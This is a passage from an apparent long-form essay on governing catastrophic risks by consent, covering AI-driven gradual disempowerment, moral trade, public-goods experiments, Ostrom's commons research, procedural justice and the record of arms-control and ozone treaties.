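Assadi also doubts that anyone can do much about value erosion. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition may not achieve much either.

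### Institutions that no longer need people

A more immediate version of the problem starts with AI taking over people's work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well both because people deliberately steer them, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in these ways.

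In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people rely on their pay to buy things. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose business to those that replace them, and most people will lose their main source of income.

Governments would face similar pressures. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which are funded by oil or other rents and so depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them. If machines also did the policing, it would have less to fear from protests. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

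People might not notice their loss of influence at first, because they could still be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 70% to 7%. They can buy as much as before, but they have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live.

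Governments could respond by taxing the new wealth and sharing it out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the scenario as a chain from widespread AI to lost jobs to unmet basic needs, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, including by meeting people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution makes citizens dependent on the state at a time when it no longer depends on them.

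Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because pensioners vote. But they live among younger workers who expect to grow old, and no country has ever consisted almost entirely of pensioners.

The evidence from oil is mixed too. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions built beforehand can survive the loss of their economic basis, though oil states still need human police and officials.

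*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including this one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If millions of voters were losing their jobs, they might well interrupt it while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to prevent this by influencing governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The tobacco industry's influence didn't last, and many countries now tax and restrict smoking heavily. But millions of smokers died in the meantime, and a similar delay could be more serious if people were losing their own influence during it.

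### Would people choose well?

Even if people keep control of their institutions, they may use that control badly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, discusses whether most people with power would eventually find the right moral view and act on it. A surprising number of readers of their drafts expected this to happen. If those readers are right, even a world dictator might produce an excellent future, because he too would work out what was good and act on it. Doubts that people would converge on the right moral view therefore count against relying on a wise ruler as well as on free people.

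Moorhouse and MacAskill have several such doubts. One is that people with different values may agree less as technology advances. They agree about health and wealth today largely because these help with almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want can both support curing a disease. With almost unlimited technology, though, the first might fill the world with beings in uniform bliss who hardly want anything, which the second would find close to worthless.

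Past moral progress is only weak evidence that progress will continue. Slaves and women helped win their own rights by protesting, but farmed chickens can't protest, and designers could build digital servants that never complain. Modern liberal values may also owe much to accidents of history, such as who won the Second World War.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might ask them only how to get what they already want. Greater wealth might make people more generous once they had bought everything they wanted for themselves, but today's billionaires give away relatively little. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

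Their main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who discover it won't want to act on it. If there aren't, there is little reason to expect people who start from different values and reflect in different ways to agree. This is a good argument against expecting full agreement. How much it matters depends on their separate claim that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. If many different worlds would be nearly as good as the best, partial agreement could be enough.

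### Trade and threats

People who disagree can still make deals. Suppose one group wants a pleasant human civilization in the Milky Way, and another wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the first group takes our galaxy and the second takes the rest, both get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such deals *moral trade* and consider them the most likely route to a near-best future. A small minority that cared about digital minds could offer everyone else something in exchange for treating those minds well, provided this required little sacrifice.

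Trade works less well when two groups each want all the resources for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods. It also requires the minority to have something to trade. A dictator doesn't need to bargain with people who own nothing, and a majority can ban something it barely cares about even if a minority values it enormously.

The ability to make deals also makes extortion possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Whether or not he pays, he is worse off than if she had never been there. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer as well.

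Suppose 98% of the world's resources go to good things and 2% to carrying out threats. If bad things weigh as much as good ones, the world is worth 98 − 2 = 96. If they weigh ten times as much, it is worth 78, and at fifty times it is worth −2. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a small share of resources spent on threats could destroy most of the future's value. At a weight of ten, the top of MacAskill's range, threats would have to take about 9% of resources to cancel out everything good. The share could be smaller if some terrible things took very few resources to produce.

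They therefore recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. But they are not sure that people with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, shows how free people can also fail to get something they all value. A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves. One example is poverty relief in distant countries.

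Suppose a town has 1,000 people, each with $100 to spare. Each resident values a dollar spent on herself at 1 and a dollar spent on distant poverty at 0.01, no matter who gives it. The table shows how much value one resident gets.

| | She keeps her $100 | She gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else gives | 100 | 1 |
| Everybody else gives | 1,099 | 1,000 |

Each person does better by keeping her money whatever the others do, so nobody gives and each gets 100. If they all gave, each would get 1,000. They would therefore all vote for a tax that made everyone give, even though none of them would give voluntarily. Such a tax is coercion, but the people who pay it can repeal it.

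The result depends on how many people share the money. If 50 people held the same $100,000, each would have $2,000 to spend on herself, while giving away the full $100,000 would be worth only $1,000 to her, so she would vote against the tax. A dictator who owned it all would keep it too. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that distributing power widely is valuable as long as people can coordinate. They warn against a world of millions of independent communities that nobody can tax.

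Researchers at Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts could replace taxes. In an *assurance contract*, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one person can block the deal by refusing. If 90% is enough, each person can hope to be among the 10% who benefit without paying. With advanced technology, some people might alter their own minds to stop caring about what the contract funds, so that nobody could expect them to pay for it. The researchers therefore think taxation by a government is the best method available, though they have not ruled out a voluntary one.

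These conclusions depend on people's preferences. The example assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. People today often give away a fixed share of their income however much good it would do, and a tax scheme would not make them want to give more. A dictator who ran out of luxuries to buy might spend more on good causes than many people who couldn't coordinate. People can agree on bad causes, such as punishing criminals far too harshly, as easily as on good ones.

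### Besides the absence of a tyrant

*how to make the future better* recommends keeping humanity's options open by preventing autocracy. It suggests stopping democracies from becoming autocratic, making it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves with AI, and preventing them from dominating the world after AGI arrives. These measures would help, but even in a world of democracies, countries could still race to automate their armies or underfund protection against pandemics.

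Free people therefore need a way to agree on rules and taxes that bind everyone, including those who would rather cheat or not pay. They also need power that doesn't depend on their labour, such as part-ownership of the machines or votes that the machines' owners cannot ignore. It would be safest to secure this power while employers and governments still need them, because afterwards they would have less to bargain with.

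These needs can conflict, since any body strong enough to enforce a bargain is worth capturing. That is a reason to limit what it may enforce and to let the people under it replace its leaders, but not to do without it. The fishers of Alanya had no ruler over their fishing grounds, but they still needed licences, a lottery and neighbours willing to confront anyone who took the wrong spot.

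## Do people keep costly rules they have agreed to?

The fishers of Alanya kept to a lottery they ran themselves, although any of them could have earned more on some days by taking a better spot. An order by consent needs people to do this on a much larger scale, by paying a tax, catching fewer fish or giving up a useful weapon without being forced to by an overseer they can't remove. Hobbes thought they would fail, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Researchers have tested his claim in the laboratory for decades, mostly with students playing for small sums.

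### The public-goods game

The usual test is the *public-goods game*. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a version in which four people each receive 20 tokens, worth real money. Each person decides in private how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. The table shows what one player earns.

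| | She keeps her 20 tokens | She gives them all |
|---|---|---|
| The other three keep theirs | 20 | 8 |
| The other three give theirs | 44 | 32 |

A player who gives away a token loses 1 and gets back 0.4, so she does better by keeping it, whatever the others do. If all four players keep all their tokens, they get 20 each, when they could have had 32 each by giving them all.

In some versions of the game, players see what the others gave and can then pay 1 token to take 3 away from someone else. A free rider gains 12 by keeping his tokens when the others give theirs (44 instead of 32), so five such penalties, which take 15 from him, would leave him worse off than if he had given. But a player who paid for all five would drop from 24 tokens to 19, so each would rather let someone else punish him. Enforcement is itself a public good, and purely selfish players would neither give nor punish.

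### Promises and penalties

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested Hobbes's claim with a related game about a shared resource, such as a fishery or a pasture. Eight players divided their tokens between the common resource and an outside job that paid 5 cents a token. If the group put *X* tokens into the resource, the resource paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, which the players shared in proportion to what they had put in. Compared with putting every token into the outside job, the group gained 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents. This gain is highest at 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72. If each player considers only their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gets about 40% of the best possible gain.

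Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, summarised this research in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998). The table shows the paper's figures for the average gain as a share of the best possible. Temptation was greater when each player had 25 tokens instead of 10, because one person could then do more damage.

| What players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
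|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fine each other, without talking | not tested | 39%, but the cost of fining wiped out the improvement |
| Talk once, then fine each other | not tested | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining |
| Agree on a plan and on their own fines | not tested | 93% |

Players with 10 tokens broke their agreements only 19 times in 368 chances, even though nobody could enforce a promise and decisions stayed anonymous. Under those conditions, talking should have made no difference to selfish players. When the totals showed that somebody had cheated, the others complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and this was often enough to make the cheat keep to the agreement again.

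Fines without discussion worked badly. Players paid to fine people who took too much, although selfish players were predicted not to, but some of those fined retaliated against whoever they suspected of fining them.

The best results came from players who had taken part in earlier experiments and could now choose their own penalties. Four of the six groups adopted fines and broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The two groups that declined to adopt fines got 56% of the best possible gain and broke their agreements 42% of the time. The results support Hobbes only in part. Promises alone helped considerably, and penalties helped most when the players had agreed on them first, but no sovereign was needed to impose them. However, the six groups had only 48 players in total, and the four groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

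Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would accept penalties they were free to leave. At the start of each of 30 rounds, 84 people chose between a community with penalties and rewards and one with neither. At first only 37% chose the one with sanctions, and they earned less than the others. By the last round 93% were choosing it. Its members were then giving 19.3 of their 20 tokens to the common project, compared with 3.2 in the other community. They were earning 51.4 tokens a round, when the most they could all have earned was 52, and members of the other community were earning 41.9.

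Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Results in five of the laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64% of people ended up in the community with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw that community's members did not earn significantly more than people outside it. This is unusually solid evidence for an experiment of this kind, at least within Europe.

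The sanctions took about five rounds to pay for themselves in most of the laboratories and about ten in Valencia. The players could also compare their community with a rival one and move to it at no cost, whereas citizens can seldom leave their country so easily.

### Does it matter who chose the rule?

A rule might work better because the people under it voted for it. This is hard to show, because groups that vote for a fine on cheating probably contain more people who dislike cheating. Suppose 70% of people in groups that voted for the fine are natural cooperators, compared with 50% in groups where an outsider imposed it. The groups that voted will cooperate more even if the vote itself changed nobody's behaviour.

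Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem. They divided students into groups of four, and everyone voted on whether to introduce a fine. A computer then randomly either followed the vote or ignored it and made the decision itself, and told the players which. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and played under the same rule, but differed in whether their group had chosen it.

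The students played in pairs. Two who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who cheated got 40 each. If only one cheated, the cheater got 60 and the cooperator got 10. The fine reduced the 60 to 48. Cooperating was then the better choice only for a player who was at least about 94% sure that the other would cooperate too, since she would gain 2 points if she was right and lose 30 if she was wrong. The fine could therefore work only if players already had confidence in each other.

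The fine's effect on cooperation was 40% larger when the players had voted for it. If an imposed fine raised cooperation by 20 percentage points, for example, the same fine would raise it by 28 after a vote. Dal Bó and colleagues also checked whether the vote worked simply by revealing that the others wanted to cooperate, and concluded that this did not explain the effect.

Nine years later, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result with a different statistical method but did not find it in a new experiment. In that experiment, people added two-digit numbers, and some groups voted on whether to be paid a fixed amount or for each correct answer. Paying for each correct answer had the same effect whether or not the group had chosen it. Nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's work, so a vote may help mainly where people's willingness to do their part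 depends on what they expect from others, as it does in overfishing and arms races.

Studies outside the laboratory have found similar results. Dal Bó and colleagues cite research finding that farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had written the rules themselves, and that Swiss cantons with more direct democracy had less tax evasion. But the selection problem applies here too, because cantons with more honest residents might also be more likely to let them vote in referendums.

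Voters can choose badly. In a review of experiments on democracy, Dal Bó reports that people's support for a useful rule may depend on how well they understand the situation. This is worrying for rules about engineered germs or AI, which few voters have had reason to study.

### Punishing the people who help

Penalties can also fall on people who cooperate. Herrmann and colleagues ran their public-goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Each group of four stayed together for ten rounds without penalties and ten with them. In every city, some players paid to punish people who had given as much as they had or more, which the researchers call *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in places such as Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities people punished generous players about as harshly as free riders. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in six of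 the cities.

| City | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In 5 of the 16 cities, penalties made no significant difference to how much people gave. Antisocial punishment seems to have been mainly revenge. Nobody knew who had punished them, but generous players were the most likely suspects, so people who lost tokens in one round often punished generous players in the next.

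Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in those where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. This is only a correlation across 16 groups of students, and it can't show whether good courts make people cooperative or cooperative people build good courts. The pattern doesn't follow the division between democracies and autocracies either, since antisocial punishment was more common in Greece, a democracy, than in Chengdu, China.

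These results count against a purely informal order in which everyone polices everyone else. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the results help explain why modern societies leave punishment to the state. Locke made the same argument for an impartial judge, and it doesn't require a judge whom nobody can remove.

### Commons that have lasted

Laboratory players are strangers who go home after an hour or two. Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who had to live with their rules, such as farmers who shared irrigation canals. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule.

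In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared shared resources that communities had managed successfully for a long time, in some cases for centuries, with others that had failed. She identified eight *design principles* that the lasting ones tended to have in common:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people must contribute is in proportion to what they receive.
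3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments allow them to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups belong to bigger ones that handle wider problems.

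The third, fourth and fifth principles come close to describing an order by consent.

Later research has largely supported the list. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good evidence for the principles, though they recommended splitting three of them into more precise parts. Most of this evidence comes from case studies, and researchers who already know a fishery has survived may be quicker to see good rules in it.

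Central control often did worse than local rules. According to Ostrom, many developing countries nationalised forests and water in the 1950s and 1960s but couldn't afford to guard them. Villagers' own limits on use lost their legal force, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, crude systems of mud, rock and timber run by farmers produced better harvests than modern concrete ones run by national agencies.

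Weak outside enforcement can damage existing cooperation. Juan Camilo Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) had villagers in rural Colombia play a game about a shared forest. Some could talk between rounds, while others faced an official limit with occasional inspections and a modest fine. The limit worked at first, but the villagers under it soon became more selfish and did worse than those who had only talked. An effective police state would inspect more often, so this is evidence against weak coercion more than against coercion in general.

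Ostrom thought bodies larger than villages were also needed to resolve conflicts between communities, check on local systems and govern resources that the whole world shares.

### Fair procedure and the police

Most people never help write the laws they live under. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that they obey largely because they consider the authorities legitimate, and that this view depends on whether the authorities treat them fairly. This kind of fairness, called *procedural justice*, means that officials let people give their side, apply the rules impartially, explain their decisions and show respect.

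For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and talked to 804 of them again a year later. Those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and legitimacy seemed to matter more than the perceived risk of punishment. People's views of the authorities depended more on how fairly officials treated them than on whether they got the result they wanted. But people reported their own offences, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police.

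Trials have since tested whether fairer treatment causes any of this. Police in Queensland, Australia, breath-tested drivers for alcohol in 60 roadside operations. In a randomly chosen half, officers followed a script that explained the test and invited the driver's views. Lorraine Mazerolle and her colleagues reported in 2013 that these drivers thought better of the police than the other drivers did, though only about 13% of all drivers returned the questionnaire. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers became less satisfied with the police. MacQueen and Bradford later blamed this partly on how the force had run the trial.

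David Weisburd and his colleagues (2022) tested whether training police in procedural justice reduces crime. They randomly assigned 120 small, high-crime areas in three American cities to officers with a week of this training or to officers without it. The trained officers behaved more respectfully and made far fewer arrests, and recorded crime was 14% lower in their areas than in the others. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people, but they did not consider the police significantly more legitimate. Fair treatment may therefore reduce crime, though this trial doesn't confirm Tyler's explanation of how. An earlier review by Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (2017) found no convincing evidence that procedural justice makes people more law-abiding.

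Fair procedure is not the same as consent. The unelected governor who imposed a fire code by decree could train his inspectors to be polite and to let restaurant owners explain themselves. If this made the owners more willing to comply, it would strengthen his rule as easily as an elected council's.

### Many small cheats and one large one

These findings are hard to apply to the whole world, partly because the laboratory groups were so small. Suppose a token put into the common project produces 1.6 tokens in total, whatever the size of the group. Each person gets back 0.4 in a group of four, about 0.13 in a group of twelve, and practically nothing in a group of 8.3 billion. Size alone does not necessarily prevent cooperation. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism in the VCM* describes earlier experiments with groups of up to 100, in which larger groups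 cooperated better than smaller ones when each person's return stayed at 0.3 per token. But to keep that return in a group of 100, each token must produce 30 in total, and few real sacrifices are that productive.

There are only about 200 governments, so their number is closer to the size of a laboratory group, but they could gain much more by cheating. In the voting experiment, a student who cheated a cooperator gained 10 points, worth 20 cents, while a government that secretly kept its missiles might be able to dictate to its neighbours.

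High average compliance also protects against some dangers much better than others. In Ostrom's resource game, the group of eight does best when it puts in 36 tokens in total, or 4.5 each. If seven players kept to that average and the eighth put in all 25 of her tokens, the group would still get about 68% of the best possible gain, and it could fine her before the next round. Overfishing and carbon emissions are similar, because each cheat does limited harm and the others have time to respond. The experiments are good evidence that groups can restrain themselves in such cases.

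Agreed rules offer little protection against the would-be destroyers whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. The groups that chose their own fines kept their agreements 96% of the time. If 96% of people in a city of a million obeyed a ban on making a deadly germ, 40,000 would still break it, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Would-be destroyers also have no wish to share in the common good and may not fear a fine.

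Consent could still help indirectly, if people who trust the police are more likely to warn them. In 2010 Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq published a survey of 300 Muslim Americans in and around New York. Those who thought the police made and enforced counterterrorism policy fairly were more willing to cooperate and report suspicious activity. But the survey measured only what people said they would do. And if a plotter works alone and tells nobody, the neighbours may have nothing to report.

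## How far have states controlled dangerous technologies by agreement?

States, like the players in Ostrom's experiments, have to keep agreements without a ruler above them. Since 1945 they have tried to control atomic energy, poison gas, germ weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals this way, with very different results.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, told a new United Nations commission that the United States would give up its bombs if certain conditions were met. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he said, in a speech that Lewis-Jones (2025) quotes in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*.

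The plan came from an earlier American report, which argued that inspection alone would fail. A reactor makes plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. The report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the system was working.

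The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the bombs first and agreeing on controls later, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet leaders also expected a Western majority in the new authority, and they didn't want foreign inspectors travelling around their country. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949.

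A more generous offer might not have helped, since Stalin was already building a bomb and seemed determined to have one. The plan is still the closest governments have come to creating the kind of power above states that Bostrom describes, though it covered only one technology. They failed to agree on it a year after Hiroshima, when the danger was obvious and there were only nine bombs to dispose of.

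### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. One reason is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civil nuclear technology. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

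The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly enough for one bomb. This is hard in a large plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, because a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore have to rely on the cameras and seals to detect losses that the measurements would miss.

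Secret sites are a bigger problem. Iraq ran a large weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and they discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it. The agency can't punish countries itself. It can report them to the UN Security Council, but the same five nuclear powers each have a veto there. Members can also legally leave the treaty with three months' notice.

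It's hard to say how much the treaty explains the gap between the number of nuclear states Kennedy feared and today's nine, because countries that didn't want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A few countries have given up bombs they already had. South Africa secretly built six and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on their territory.

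The five recognised nuclear powers have only partly kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. By January 2026 it had about 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Most of this reduction of more than 80% came from the end of the Cold War and separate treaties between Washington and Moscow.

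### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, holds all 193 members to the same rules. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors watched the destruction, and Western governments helped Russia pay for its destruction plants. The work was supposed to take ten years but took 26, ending when the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon in July 2023.

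Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, since many of the ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection anywhere at short notice, but no member did so in the first 25 years.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cheated anyway. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American bombing, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The other members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021. In 2018 somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. Inspectors confirmed which chemical it was, and Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stockpile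 the year before.

The convention has therefore worked much better against large arsenals than against small hidden supplies. That is still a considerable achievement, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent to use it on a battlefield. But the same record would give little protection if a few grams of the banned substance could start a pandemic.

### Germ weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. For most of its existence the convention's support office has had three or four staff, while the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500.

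The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then expanded its own weapons programme. It set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Much better evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Two years later Matthew Meselson and his colleagues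 showed that nearly all the victims they could trace had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Negotiators spent several years drafting an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and could expose commercial secrets and defence research. The first objection is serious because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow weapons. A culture that doubles every half hour grows a millionfold in ten hours, so a government could keep a few vials in a freezer instead of a stockpile and grow more when it wanted to.

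Inspectors could still be useful without finding a vial, because regular visits would have made Biopreparat's huge production plants much harder to explain. Brookings' *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world* recommends "societal verification" for microbiology and AI, which usually means relying on scientists and other citizens to report violations. Pasechnik's defection supports the idea, but it came some fifteen years after the violations began.

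### The ozone layer

The most successful treaty on a dangerous technology is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Under the protocol, governments agreed to cut the main CFCs by half by the end of the century. They soon found they could go faster, and rich countries phased out these CFCs almost completely by 1996.

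The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid for by richer countries has given them billions of dollars to convert their factories. The treaty also bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Every country eventually joined. Production and use of these chemicals have fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

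Governments report their own production of CFCs, but others can detect the gases once they escape into the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and his colleagues found that annual emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Another group used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell back within a few years.

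Conditions in the CFC industry made agreement easier. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. DuPont resisted regulation for years, but it could also expect to sell the replacements. Many of these replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down too.

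### What made the difference?

The table compares the five cases.

| Agreement | Detecting violations | Suppliers | Substitute | Help offered | Powerful states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Feasible if inspectors could enter | Few | None | Civil nuclear technology | Divided |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Few | An ally's protection, for some | Civil nuclear technology | Mostly in favour |
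| Chemical Weapons Convention | Good for large stockpiles | Many | Conventional weapons | Money for destruction | In favour |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very poor | Many | Other weapons | Little | In favour, but one cheated |
| Montreal Protocol | Good, from the air itself | Few | Affordable chemicals | Money and extra time | In favour |

Five cases are too few to test five explanations separately, particularly because the ozone treaty had every advantage at once. The bans on chemical and biological weapons make the most useful comparison, since both cover materials with many suppliers and peaceful uses. The chemical treaty has inspectors, and it led to the destruction of the declared arsenals. The biological treaty has none, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, built the largest germ weapons programme in history after joining it. But inspections may not explain the whole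 difference, because the chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when Moscow was short of money and more willing to cooperate.

Inspection works when inspectors can detect a violation before it becomes dangerous. Scientists caught the Chinese factories late, but still in time, because thousands of tonnes of extra CFCs only slowed the ozone layer's recovery. Nuclear inspectors have less room for error, since a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, and biological inspectors have almost none.

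The success of a ban also depends on how much governments want the technology. President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, before negotiations on the convention were complete, partly because his advisers thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Armies had also found gas unreliable. States would therefore probably be harder to persuade than the record suggests if they expected a technology to decide wars or make them rich.

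### How free was the choice?

The ozone treaty comes closest to an order based on consent. Its members can change the rules, and the rules bind powerful countries at least as tightly as weak ones. Its trade ban puts pressure on countries outside the treaty, but nobody threatened them with military force.

Non-proliferation has depended much more on pressure. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan stop work towards a nuclear bomb by threatening to withdraw its support. Germany and Japan have not built one, partly because the United States promises to defend them. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions had deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting a nuclear weapons programme. If he is right, studies that look only at imposed sanctions underestimate how effective sanctions are, because they leave out the countries that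 were deterred by the threat alone.

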